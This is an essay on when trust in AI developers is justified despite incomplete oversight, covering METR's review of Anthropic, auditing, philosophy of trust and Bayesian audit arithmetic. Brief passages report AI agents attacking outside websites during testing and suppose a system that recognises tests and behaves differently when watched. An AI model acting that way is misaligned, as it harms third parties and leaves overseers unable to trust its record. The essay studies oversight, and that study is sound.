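# Justified trust in AI developers when oversight is incomplete

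## What it means to trust an AI developer that cannot be fully checked

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the most capable level available, such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. These companies train their systems in private, test them largely in private, and then tell customers, governments and the public how safe the systems are. Outside organisations have begun to check these statements, with growing access, but no outsider can yet confirm all of them. Anyone who acts on the statements therefore trusts the developer to some degree, and the question is when the evidence justifies that trust.

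Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let a frontier model summarise patients' records for its doctors, and the developer states that the model is safe for this kind of work. The hospital can learn a good deal alone by running the model on a few hundred old records, having doctors mark the errors, and comparing the count with that of junior staff. It is harder for the hospital to check how the developer reached its conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits, and its many contributors include staff of organisations that evaluate AI companies. It observes that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, and usually doesn't let readers judge whether the result applies in other settings or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. The hospital also cannot see whether the developer has changed the model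 since the test, which faults the developer's staff found and judged minor, or how well the developer protects the patient data it receives.

This gap is wide even for someone who reads everything a developer publishes. In August 2026 Anthropic issued a risk report that partly covered how much its own AI systems were speeding up the development of new ones, which matters for safety because the pace of development governs how fast the dangers grow. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, then spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and read a private version of the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating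 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, dates that customers had no way of learning. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though this figure is self-reported and deserves caution.

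METR's readers cannot see all of its evidence. Anthropic had a contractual right to remove non-public information from the published text, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its top-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and indicate which findings depended on the removed evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make the work harder for others to check. He defended them as a way to protect commercial secrets and to avoid giving others a road map they might use to go faster.

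METR noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers shared the uncertainty. The developer therefore also lacks some of the knowledge that outsiders lack, and could not provide it even by being fully candid.

### Reliance, trust and justified trust

Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform as needed. The hospital relies on its lifts, its power supply and its software. Trust is reliance that leaves the other party some discretion and accepts the risk of being let down. The hospital trusts the developer, in this sense, because the developer goes on making choices about updates, security and disclosure that the hospital neither directs nor sees. (Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine, or only rely on it.)

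Bareis writes in *The trustification of AI* (2024) that if users had perfect knowledge of their technology and perfect control over it, talk of trusting it would be redundant. Incomplete oversight creates the need for trust, so it cannot be an objection to trust as such. Trust also saves effort, since a hospital that can safely leave some matters to its supplier has more staff for its patients. But incomplete oversight does raise the question of what grounds users have for trusting a developer.

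Trustworthiness is the competence and motivation that make a party deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Justified trust, which some writers call warranted trust, is trust supported by evidence good enough for what is at stake. If a hospital signs a contract with a trustworthy developer without evidence that it is trustworthy, the hospital's trust is unjustified, even though the developer deserves it. A hospital with excellent evidence may still be let down, but its trust was justified. How much evidence is enough depends on how the model will be used. Evidence that is good enough for summaries that a doctor will check against the record may be far from enough for letting the model set drug doses.

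Trust is also always trust to do something in particular. Bareis takes from Nickel and colleagues, who write on trust in technology, the formula "B is trustworthy for person A with regard to the performance of x". The question "Do you trust Anthropic?" leaves out the x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why the x matters. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold meant to serve as an early warning. Someone who accepts METR's reading has some reason to trust Anthropic's August report on the overall level of danger at that date, and rather less reason to trust the same report on the pace of change.

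Policy documents often leave trust undefined. Bareis found that the European Union's rules on AI promote "trustworthy AI" as a goal but contain no definition of trust. In his account, the EU labels its whole system for certifying AI products as trustworthy without explaining who is trusting whom to do what.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults released on 30 September, found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none at all. Only 24 percent had some or a lot. The survey is strong evidence of people's attitudes, but it does not settle whether the leaders deserve more trust. The question also named no task, so a respondent who would trust OpenAI to bill a credit card correctly, but not to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, had to give one answer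 for both. Distrust does harm when it spreads, as Bareis says, but distrustful citizens also catch badly run systems and empty promises, so low trust is not simply a fault for the industry to repair.

### What checking can mean

People use "evaluated", "verified" and "audited" almost interchangeably when they talk about AI companies, but the differences matter to a buyer. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it, and verification as checking whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a structured outside examination of a developer's claims and practices that uses non-public information, and it normally involves both evaluation and verification.

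The hospital's trial on old records is an evaluation, and even a very good one may verify nothing the developer has said. Verification would mean that an outsider confirmed that the developer ran the medical test it reports, on the version it now sells, and got the score it published. That would still leave open whether the test was useful. An auditor would check both the developer's claims and the test's usefulness, and would also compare the company's procedures with some standard. However, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that nobody has yet settled what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer entails, so the hospital learns little from hearing only that a developer has been audited.

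Full verification would mean checking every claim that matters without relying on the developer's honesty. The developer would have to make claims precise enough to be true or false. Checkers would need the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), internal test results, incident reports and training records, with some assurance that the company had not doctored any of it. They would also need a team able to examine this material. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that any development role without a counterpart on the audit team goes unaudited. Checkers would then need an agreed method for reaching a verdict from the evidence, and they would have to keep checking, because a sound conclusion about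 an AI system can mislead within days or weeks of a change.

No AI developer can be fully checked today, and lack of access is only part of the reason. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers do report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. If she is right, even an auditor with full access could not verify the claims that matter most. Brundage and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion using a four-step scale of how much confidence an audit supports. Only the top step lets auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and neither of the top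 two steps is feasible yet.

Even the deepest access that an evaluator has publicly obtained leaves much unchecked. In October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk teams. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model design. Six capable people with that access should learn a great deal, but they cannot check every claim that matters at a company developing several models at once, and most of what they see reaches them through systems that the company runs.

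A developer could be fully verified without making everything public. Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as the details of how a criminal might use a model to help make a biological weapon. An AI auditor could review confidential information and publish an opinion, as financial auditors do. The hospital would then have to decide whether to trust the auditor.

### Who does the trusting

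Like the hospital, many users mainly need to know whether the system will do their task well enough, whether it will stay the same, and what happens to their data. Few can check these things themselves. Many buy products that other firms have built on a frontier model, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

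Governments use AI too, but they also write rules for it, so they need to know about more than the systems on sale, including unreleased models and internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company. Policymakers are turning to evaluators for help. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed one law that sets standards for organisations employing evaluators and another that creates a registry of them.

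Investors want to know whether a safety claim hides a future loss. This mattered when METR published because Anthropic was planning to offer its shares to the public later that month, in what KSL described as possibly the largest such offering ever. The pace of internal progress affects the value of those shares as well as safety. Insurers need to know how likely and how large losses could be to set premiums, and some that lack this information have excluded AI harms from coverage altogether.

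The public differs from all of these because it has made no decision. A person who never opens a chatbot can still be harmed by the theft of a model, or by a system that a company runs only for its own staff. Such a person needs good reason to think that the risk to bystanders is low, and that somebody would speak up if it were not.

Developers also need reason to trust one another. On 12 September 2026, after incidents in which AI agents under test attacked outside websites, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. A company that slows down alone loses ground, so each needs to know whether its rivals have slowed too, and Amodei's proposal gives outside evaluators the job of finding out. This may be the most awkward case, because the evidence most likely to convince a competitor could also help it improve its own models. McCandlish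 defended the redactions on the grounds that the missing details would help others speed up.

These groups also have to judge two kinds of claim. "This model makes fewer than two errors in a hundred summaries" would be a claim about a system, and running the system is a fair way to test it. "We test every model before our own staff use it" and "we will tell you when we change the model" would be claims about a company. Judging those takes records, interviews and some understanding of what the company stands to gain by cutting corners, and even good records can't settle whether it will keep a promise about the future. An honest and careful company can sell a system with a fault that nobody found, and a careless one can sell a system that happens to work well. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole from a part, as when someone tests a model in isolation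 and infers that the developer is managing its risks. The hospital has to judge both kinds of claim, because the test score is useful only if the model that earned it is the one now on the ward, and the hospital relies on the company's word for that.

Writers give three main answers to whether trust in an AI developer can be justified when the developer cannot be fully checked. The first is that thorough but partial scrutiny is enough, as it is for company accounts, if the checkers are independent and the depth of the check suits the decision. The second, stricter answer is that only near-complete verification will do where the stakes are highest and a single missed violation could do irreversible harm. The third is that trust is the wrong attitude towards companies with so much to gain, and that enforceable constraints should replace it. Such constraints have wide public support, with 86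 percent of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll saying they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

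## How trust in people, machines and companies differs

A hospital that buys a frontier model depends on the software, the company that sells it and the company's employees. Everyday English uses the word "trust" for all three relationships. People trust a friend with a secret, a bank with their savings and a phone battery to last the day. Most philosophers of trust start from trust between people, and their conclusions apply so poorly to machines that some of them think the phrase "trustworthy AI" makes no sense. This disagreement affects what evidence the hospital should ask for and whom it can blame when the model leaves a patient's allergy out of a summary.

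### Reliance plus something more

Philosophers broadly agree that trusting people involves more than relying on them. The usual illustration is Immanuel Kant, who supposedly took his daily walk at so regular an hour that the people of Königsberg could plan around it. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, traces the use of this example to Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. The townspeople relied on Kant, but they did not trust him to walk. If he had stayed in bed one day, he would have inconvenienced them without wronging them, because he had made no commitment to them.

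Baier argues that trust also involves goodwill. People who trust others count on them to care, at least enough not to do harm, which explains why failed trust hurts differently from other disappointments. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, lists ordinary let-downs such as a computer that will not start, a lift that is out of order, and a dog that tears up the couch while its owner is at work. These disappoint people without betraying them. A friend who repeats a secret does betray the person who shared it, because the friend knew that person was counting on them.

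Ryan uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. Even if the women know this, they can predict his behaviour and plan around it. They rely on him without trusting him, and if he started treating them badly, he could disappoint them but not betray them.

Goodwill is a demanding condition for trust, though. A patient may trust a surgeon she met that morning, who has no particular feeling for her. Katherine Hawley's 2014 account handles such cases better. On her view, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but decline to rely on them. Where there is no commitment, neither attitude fits, which is why nobody trusts or distrusts a doctor to repair a car.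 Kant had made no commitment to the town, so her account correctly classes the townspeople's attitude to him as reliance rather than trust.

On Hawley's account, whether a developer has breached trust depends on what it has undertaken to do. If a company never promised to tell customers when it changes a model, its silence about a change is not a breach of trust, however inconvenient. A hospital that wants to be able to trust the company to report changes should first get that promise.

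Russell Hardin, a political theorist, required less for trust than either of them. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argued that I trust you when I believe you have reason to take my interests seriously as part of your own, usually because you want our relationship to continue. A shopkeeper who wants regular customers meets this standard even if he feels no affection for them. Viehoff notes that such permissive accounts are attractive because they can explain cooperation among people who act strategically as well as among people who act from kindness. Ryan objects that if trust were only a rational forecast of someone's behaviour, the sexist employer would count as trusted. Hardin could reply that the employer values avoiding lawsuits and does not value his staff. But this distinction is slight, and it may be hard to draw at all for a company that keeps its promises mainly to keep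 its customers.

Ryan cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but may reasonably differ about whether to trust them. Peace treaties and amnesties depend on this freedom, since they require people to trust those who have broken their word before. It is admirable in a peacemaker but less suitable for a hospital manager, who takes the risk on behalf of patients and owes them reasons. Trust that goes well beyond the evidence can be generous, and even wise, without being justified in the sense that matters here.

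### The argument that nobody can trust a machine

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The group wanted three things to deserve trust: the technology, the people and organisations behind it, and the wider social and technical system around it. Ryan accepts trust in people and organisations but denies that the technology can be an object of trust. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, had already called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", and Joshua Hatherley argued in 2020 that the idea rests on a misunderstanding in medicine too.

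Their argument has two premises. The first is that a person can trust something only if it could act from goodwill towards them, or could have a commitment to them and bear the blame for breaking it. The second is that AI systems have no goodwill and cannot bear commitments or blame. They conclude that nobody can trust an AI system, and that people who think they do are either relying on it or mistaken about what it is. On this view, calling an AI system untrustworthy is as confused as calling it trustworthy.

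The examples already given support the premise about trust. Betrayal seems possible only where there is trust, and only beings with motives can betray. Hatherley makes the same distinction between predicting that people will do something and judging that they ought to do it.

Ryan supports the premise about machines by considering goodwill and responsibility. Acting from goodwill requires that something matter to the agent. A program may detect that a user is distressed and select a gentle reply, but the user's trust does not move it, because nothing matters to it. Responsibility requires understanding what others expect and being free to refuse for a good reason. For example, if a friend asks a trustworthy person to keep secret that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement, that person can see that they should go to the police.

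Ryan contrasts this with a story by Herman Tavani about a robot chauffeur. Tavani imagines that his wife urgently needs to get to hospital and that he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and resists his attempts to take the wheel. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the robot's programming left it no alternative.

AI systems can be trusted if trusting only means calculating that the other party will probably perform. Ryan accepts this but says that such trust is just reliance, so he would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and keep "trustworthy" for the organisations that use AI.

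The argument about words reflects a worry about blame. If people say that a model betrayed its users, the company that made it can claim to have been let down too. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who argued in 2018 that no one should trust AI, expected malicious companies to evade liability this way, by pointing to the autonomy of their software. Andreas Matthias had offered a respectable version of the excuse in 2004, when he argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for everything it does. Ryan answers that companies have always had to ensure that what they sell does not cause harm, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made the decision. He thinks it would be good if liability made developers slower and more careful.

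The worry about blame is reasonable, but a person could accept it without accepting the conceptual argument, and vice versa. It is also partly a psychological claim, for which the evidence is weak. Viehoff cites experiments by Malle and Ullman, which found that people willing to judge AI systems as trustworthy or untrustworthy were no more inclined than others to hold those systems fully responsible. People seem able to call a system untrustworthy and still hold its manufacturer responsible.

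### Replies

Defenders of trust in AI reject different parts of the argument. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) identify four approaches among them and compare how each handles the requirement that a trusted party have motives.

Several writers deny that trust requires the other party to have motives. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues hold that trust begins when monitoring stops. A doctor who uses a diagnostic program for the first time checks its results and adjusts her opinion of it. After enough good results she stops checking, and from then on trusts it. C. Thi Nguyen similarly holds that trusting something means relying on it without questioning it, so a person can trust a rope or the ground underfoot. Durán and Pozzi doubt that reliance becomes trust merely because monitoring stops, since people rely on many things they never check. Nguyen's view also has the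 odd result that the people of Königsberg did come to trust Kant, once they stopped wondering whether he would appear.

Ferrario and Nguyen's point still matters for oversight. The doctors in the hospital will probably check the first hundred summaries against the records with some care, and the ten-thousandth hardly at all. By then they depend on the model most, and the good results that led them to relax may have come from an earlier version of it.

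In Philip Nickel's account, trusting an AI application means giving it discretion over something of value and expecting it to do what it is for. The moral obligation to make sure that it does falls on its designers and developers. Nickel therefore rejects the premise that only a being capable of commitment can be an object of trust, though he agrees that a machine cannot be to blame. Durán and Pozzi ask whether this is really trust in the makers. Margit Sutrop says that it is, and that all talk of trust in AI is talk of trust in the people and institutions behind it. Her view accepts the argument's conclusion that machines cannot be objects of trust. It has its own difficulty, because the makers of a system that learns cannot always foresee what it will do. A patient could have every reason to trust the engineers and still be harmed by something none of them anticipated.

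Other defenders dispute the premise about machines. Georg Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI systems, comparing them to Bruno Latour's example of the Berlin key, which its owner cannot pull out of the lock without locking the door. They count the key as an agent in this weak sense because it helps to enforce a rule. This seems to be the least convincing of the replies, because a key can meet that standard and still be unable to owe us an explanation. Durán and Pozzi make the same point about responsibility.

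One could also accept everything Ryan says about trust between people but deny that it settles what trust in AI should mean. Both kinds of trust would apply in situations of risk and require reliability as well as something ethical. For an AI system, though, the ethical requirement would concern fairness, openness and human oversight, not its motives. Programs that detect skin cancer show why a buyer might want such a notion. Some match or outperform specialists in tests, but some of these have turned out to do significantly worse on dark skin, which a buyer who asked only for the overall accuracy would miss. One could answer that such a program is simply unreliable for some patients, and that no new kind of trust is needed to say so. Whichever description buyers prefer, it matters more that they ask how well a program works for different groups of patients.

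Viehoff instead asks what we want the concept of trust to do, and compares accounts that reserve trust for beings like us with accounts that extend it to things. He finds that either kind of account would serve if everybody used the word in the same way. He then points out a problem that critics such as Ryan overlook. If nobody can trust a machine, nobody can distrust one either, and people can only decline to rely on it. He thinks that people who are more or less forced to use a technology they can't understand need distrust, with its anger and suspicion, and that expressing it may push designers to do better.

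Viehoff's argument is strongest where users do not know who is behind a system. The hospital knows, and can direct its distrust at the developer, who can explain, apologise or pay. But a patient who learns only that "the computer" wrote the summary doesn't know whom else to distrust, and it would be strange to tell her that distrusting the computer is a conceptual mistake.

Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "trust". Defenders and critics agree that an AI system has to be reliable, and neither side wants to excuse its makers. On the definition given earlier, people can trust AI systems, much as Nickel says. But they cannot expect a system to have the things that make trust in a person reasonable, such as a conscience, a reputation to protect or a fear of punishment. The replies that hold up best take this difference into account.

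### Systems that pursue goals, and minds that nobody can open

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and frontier models no longer fit that description. They can plan and carry out long sequences of actions without instructions for each step, and in 2026 some attacked outside websites during testing. When a system pursues goals and can mislead the people checking it, its failures look more like a friend's betrayal than a lift breaking down.

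A program can pursue a goal persistently without being moved by the fact that someone is counting on it, and nobody yet knows how to hold it to account in a way that would matter to it. Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh, whom Durán and Pozzi discuss, say that reserving agency for humans is unjustified, and they tie a system's capacity for betrayal to its purpose and to the possibility of deception. But even on their view, it isn't clear that the system would be the right party to blame.

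Ryan assumes that we judge reliability by past performance. This works for lifts, because a lift performs the same whether or not it is being inspected. But if an AI system can recognise a test and act differently during it, its record is no longer a sound guide to its future conduct. The system would then be like Potter's employer, whose staff can rely on him only in the conditions that produce his good behaviour. To predict from its record how the system will act in new conditions, we would have to know what it is trying to achieve, which is very close to knowing its motives.

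The advice to rely on AI systems without trusting them is harder to follow than it looks. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that reliance suggests law-like regularity, which AI systems often lack, so our dealings with them involve the uncertainty typical of trust. An agent that can deceive adds to that uncertainty. Its users need the kind of evidence they would want about a person, but they lack most of the usual ways of getting it.

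We cannot look inside people's minds either, yet we trust colleagues all the time, mostly on indirect evidence. They grew up with norms that we also know, and have had years of practice in following them. They face sanctions for dishonesty. A surgeon who lies about an operation, for example, can lose her licence, her income and her friends. Over a long acquaintance, we see hundreds of small occasions on which colleagues could have cheated and did not, many of which nobody had arranged as a test. We also assume that their minds work roughly like our own, so that guilt and fear affect them as they affect us.

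These supports sometimes fail. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients reasonably assumed, as patients do, that she was qualified, and would have changed their minds had they known she was not.

The usual reasons for trusting people apply poorly to AI systems. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but this deters the model only if it in some sense wants to avoid that outcome, which would also give it a reason to hide its faults. A developer can also replace a model while keeping the product's name, so a doctor's six months of good experience may have been with an earlier model. Models have learnt from human writing how people talk about honesty and duty, but this is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than a colleague's years of acting on those values.

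In some ways, a model is easier to test than a colleague. Testers can run it through the same case a thousand times, or through invented emergencies, and can study its internal workings to some extent. How much this can establish is a large and separate question. Durán and colleagues have argued that we may be justified in believing a system's results without understanding how it works inside, if the process that produces them is reliable. He accepts technical performance, sound scientific practice in building and using the system, and scrutiny by other researchers as grounds for this belief, and most people trust a laboratory on roughly the same grounds.

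Durán and Pozzi acknowledge two weaknesses in this approach. A medical system might tell one patient with cancer that he is healthy and still count as reliable, because it is right often enough overall. And people judging a system usually have only some of the relevant indicators, so they give those too much weight, a problem Durán and Pozzi call the "tyranny of the few". Partial oversight of a developer carries the same risk. If outsiders can see test scores but not incident reports, they will tend to judge the developer by the test scores alone.

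### What kind of thing is a company?

Unlike a machine, a company can make promises, sign contracts, apologise and pay damages. But it has no single mind whose goodwill one could come to know, as a friend does, and its staff, managers and owners change. Ryan reports that philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can itself be trusted, or whether trusting it means trusting the people in it. His example of a passenger who resents an airline for poor service, without resenting any particular member of the crew, suggests that we hold organisations to commitments of their own. He also gives the example of eBay, where users rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company to act against fraud.

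Both views are useful to the hospital. If it trusts particular people at the developer, such as a head of safety with a good reputation, their resignation is a reason to reconsider. If it trusts the company itself, it should look for written duties, budgets, procedures and enforceable contracts, which outlast individuals. Hawley's account suits companies better than Baier's, since a company's commitments are usually written down and its goodwill is hard to define.

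In *Trust and Commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), the psychologists Toshio Yamagishi and Midori Yamagishi distinguished trust, an expectation based on the other party's character and intentions, from assurance, which is based on the incentives the other party faces. They used this distinction to explain why Americans expressed more trust in people in general than Japanese respondents did, even though Japanese society has a reputation for close and stable relationships. Such relationships provide assurance because anyone who cheats in them suffers consequences, but this is different from believing that strangers are good. Potter's employer likewise gives his staff assurance but no grounds for trust.

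Manzini and colleagues draw a similar distinction from the philosophical literature, which calls assured reliance "confidence". A patient may know nothing about the motives of the doctor on duty and still be confident of decent treatment because of professional norms, certificates and laws. They report the view that when we cannot form beliefs about the other party's motives, and especially when its interests may conflict with ours, we should depend on guarantees that reduce the need for trust. This clearly applies to frontier developers, which have competitors to beat and investors to satisfy, and whose work is largely hidden from outsiders.

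Assurance cannot fully replace trust in developers, because an incentive works only where somebody would notice a violation. An employer who behaves well for fear of the courts may behave quite differently where no court could find out, for instance in the private conversations that decide who gets promoted. A developer under incomplete oversight also has areas that nobody else sees, and there its customers depend on the character of the company and its staff. The further checks and penalties reach into those areas, the less customers have to rely on character. How far they reach at present is an empirical question.

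In a 2023 talk called *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguished interpersonal trust, which comes from knowing someone, from social trust, which lets strangers deal with one another safely because laws and technology make their behaviour predictable. He warned that people confuse the two. They already mistake companies for friends, he said, and AI that talks like a person will make this worse. People will treat it as a friend when it is really a service that a company runs for its own purposes, and the company will be able to exploit the confusion. Schneier proposed regulating the organisations that control AI.

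Manzini and colleagues offer some support for the psychological part of this, citing research in which human-like behaviour inspires trust and can even make up for low reliability. They also cite studies of people who formed emotional bonds with AI companions while knowing they were talking to a machine. In the hospital, a courteous model that remembers a doctor's preferences may make her feel well looked after, but that feeling is not evidence of what the developer does with the patients' records.

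More trust is therefore not always better. O'Neill has long argued that the proper aim is trustworthiness and well-placed trust, and that raising the general level of trust is a poor substitute. In a passage that Ryan quotes, she says that deceivers can attract trust and the trustworthy can fail to get it. On this view, the low trust found in the Quinnipiac poll is not a problem for AI company leaders to solve by persuasion, because good advertising could improve a company's ratings without making it more reliable. A company could instead give people better ways to tell whether it deserves their trust, and then accept their verdict. Manzini and colleagues similarly criticize some research on trust in AI for assuming that trust is good because it leads people to adopt products. Companies could use such findings to win trust they have not earned.

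### Judging the assistant and its developer separately

The account by Manzini and colleagues is the most useful of these for a buyer because it turns the distinctions into questions. All six authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so they were writing partly about trust in their own employer. They treat the AI assistant and its developer as separate objects of trust and judge each on competence, meaning the ability to do what users expect, and alignment, meaning agreement with users' values and interests.

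The hospital then needs to know whether the model can write accurate summaries and whether it is guided by the patient's interests, for example by not smoothing over an awkward finding to please the doctor who asked. It also needs to know whether the developer can build and test such a model properly, and whether the developer's motives are compatible with the hospital's.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant whose developer trained it further on posts from an internet forum where amateurs discuss their illnesses. It would give fluent but unsafe advice even if the company had good intentions. They also imagine a holiday-booking assistant that its user regards as a trusted friend, but that the developer has designed to favour airlines and hotels that pay for preferential treatment. Because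 this assistant works as its developer intended, no test of its competence would reveal the problem, and one would have to learn about the company's business arrangements to find it.

One account holds that an AI assistant can deserve trust only if its developer has the competence and motives to make it trustworthy. This seems to tie trust in the assistant too closely to trust in the developer. Even a careless company sometimes sells a good system, so a hospital that tested one thoroughly would have some reason to use it for the task it tested. But the hospital would have no reason to expect the next version to be as good. The quality of the developer matters most for what the hospital cannot test itself and for what happens later.

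For a company, "alignment" depends on whether it would act against its customers' interests when doing so was profitable and hard to detect. No supplier's interests match its customers' completely, and customers generally accept that a pharmacy wants to make money. It can also be unclear whose interests should count. The hospital may want short summaries that save time, while a patient may want her psychiatric history kept out of a summary for the eye clinic. Manzini and colleagues leave open whose values an assistant should serve.

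They want evidence at three levels. In design, developers should test their assistants throughout development, including how people behave when they use them. Within the organisation, companies should publish principles and risk frameworks, and make internal testers independent of the teams that build the product. Outside the company, regulators, auditors and professional bodies should check that these arrangements are real and give users a way to seek redress.

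None of the levels is enough without the others. Developers cannot foresee every use of an assistant, so good design will not prevent every harm. Commercial incentives put pressure on internal procedures, and companies sometimes have legitimate reasons to keep the details secret. Outside bodies have to work out who is accountable when one company makes the model and another builds the product. In this account, all the documentation together is only a "signal of trustworthiness" and falls short of proof. The account also does not settle how much evaluation would be enough to justify trust, so the hospital can use it to decide where to look but not when to stop.

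The following table sets out how the three cases compare.

| | What would justify trust | What evidence bears on it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Competence for the task, with goodwill or a commitment that the person will honour | Long acquaintance, qualifications, conduct when cheating would have been easy, the sanctions the person faces | A mistake or a betrayal, for which others can blame the person |
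| Machine | Reliable performance of the task by the version in use, and goals that do not conflict with the user's | Tests, results in use, study of its internal workings, knowledge of how its makers built it | A fault, or the competent pursuit of the wrong goal, for which responsibility falls on people and companies |
| Company | Competence, clear commitments, and motives or incentives strong enough to keep them | Records, audits, contracts, past conduct, the penalties for breaking its word | Negligence, concealment or a broken promise, for which customers and courts can seek redress |

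## How much checking is enough

Probability theory can help the hospital decide when it has checked enough. The hospital can use it to work out how much a clean audit report should reduce its suspicion of a developer, and how low that suspicion must be before it makes sense to rely on the developer. Nobody has measured the quantities involved for AI companies, so every figure in the hospital's calculations is illustrative.

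### What a clean report is worth

Suppose the hospital initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the developer is hiding a serious violation, such as selling a version of the model that failed the developer's own medical safety tests. An auditor then examines the company. If there is a violation, the auditor has a 70 percent chance of finding it (the audit's detection probability). If there is none, the auditor has a 5 percent chance of reporting one by mistake (a false alarm). The auditor reports no violation.

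It helps to imagine 1,000 developers in this position. A hundred are hiding a violation, and the auditor misses 30 of those. The other 900 are hiding nothing, and the auditor correctly clears 855 of them. Of the 885 clean reports, 30 are wrong, so the hospital should now put the chance of a hidden violation at 30/885, or 3.4 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does the same sum for any starting figures. If p is the chance of a violation before the audit (the prior), d the detection probability and f the false alarm rate, then

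P(violation | clean report) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

A clean report from a weaker audit is much weaker evidence. If the auditor has a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation, it misses 70 of the hundred violations, and a clean report lowers the chance of a violation only to 7.6 percent. Both auditors could truthfully write that they found no violations, so to judge either report the hospital needs some idea of how likely that auditor was to detect a violation if there was one.

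Adverse reports can also be wrong. Among the thousand developers, the stronger auditor would report 70 real violations and 45 false ones, so an adverse report raises the chance of a violation to 61 percent. That is ample reason to investigate, but treating every adverse report as a verdict would condemn an innocent company nearly four times in ten.

A second audit helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Another auditor with the same 70 percent chance of success would find 21 of the 30 violations that the first one missed, and two clean reports would lower the hospital's chance of facing a violation from 3.4 percent to 1.1 percent. But if the second auditor reads the same documents, runs the same tests and so misses the same violations, it will clear the same 30 developers and the chance will stay at 3.4 percent. Real pairs of auditors presumably fall in between.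 If no auditor could have found half of the violations that the first one missed, a second clean report lowers the chance to about 2.1 percent.

### When the remaining risk is small enough

Whether 3.4 percent is low enough depends on what the hospital stands to gain and lose. Let G be the gain from relying on the developer when all is well, compared with carrying on without the model, and L the loss from relying on it when there is a hidden violation. If the chance of a violation is p, relying is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, and this is positive only when

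p < G / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold. If L is 20 times G, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 percent, and one clean report from the stronger auditor is enough. If L is 100 times G, the threshold is 1/101, or 1.0 percent, and even two independent audits fall just short.

| What the hospital has | Chance of a hidden violation | Largest loss at which relying still pays |
|---|---|---|
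| No audit | 10% | 9 times the gain |
| One clean report, 30% detection | 7.6% | 12 times the gain |
| One clean report, 70% detection | 3.4% | 28 times the gain |
| Two clean reports, 70% detection, same blind spots | 3.4% | 28 times the gain |
| Two clean reports, 70% detection, independent | 1.1% | 90 times the gain |

By the same algebra, with a 10 percent prior, a single audit would need a detection probability of 57 percent when the loss is 20 times the gain, 91 percent at 100 times and 99 percent at 1,000 times.

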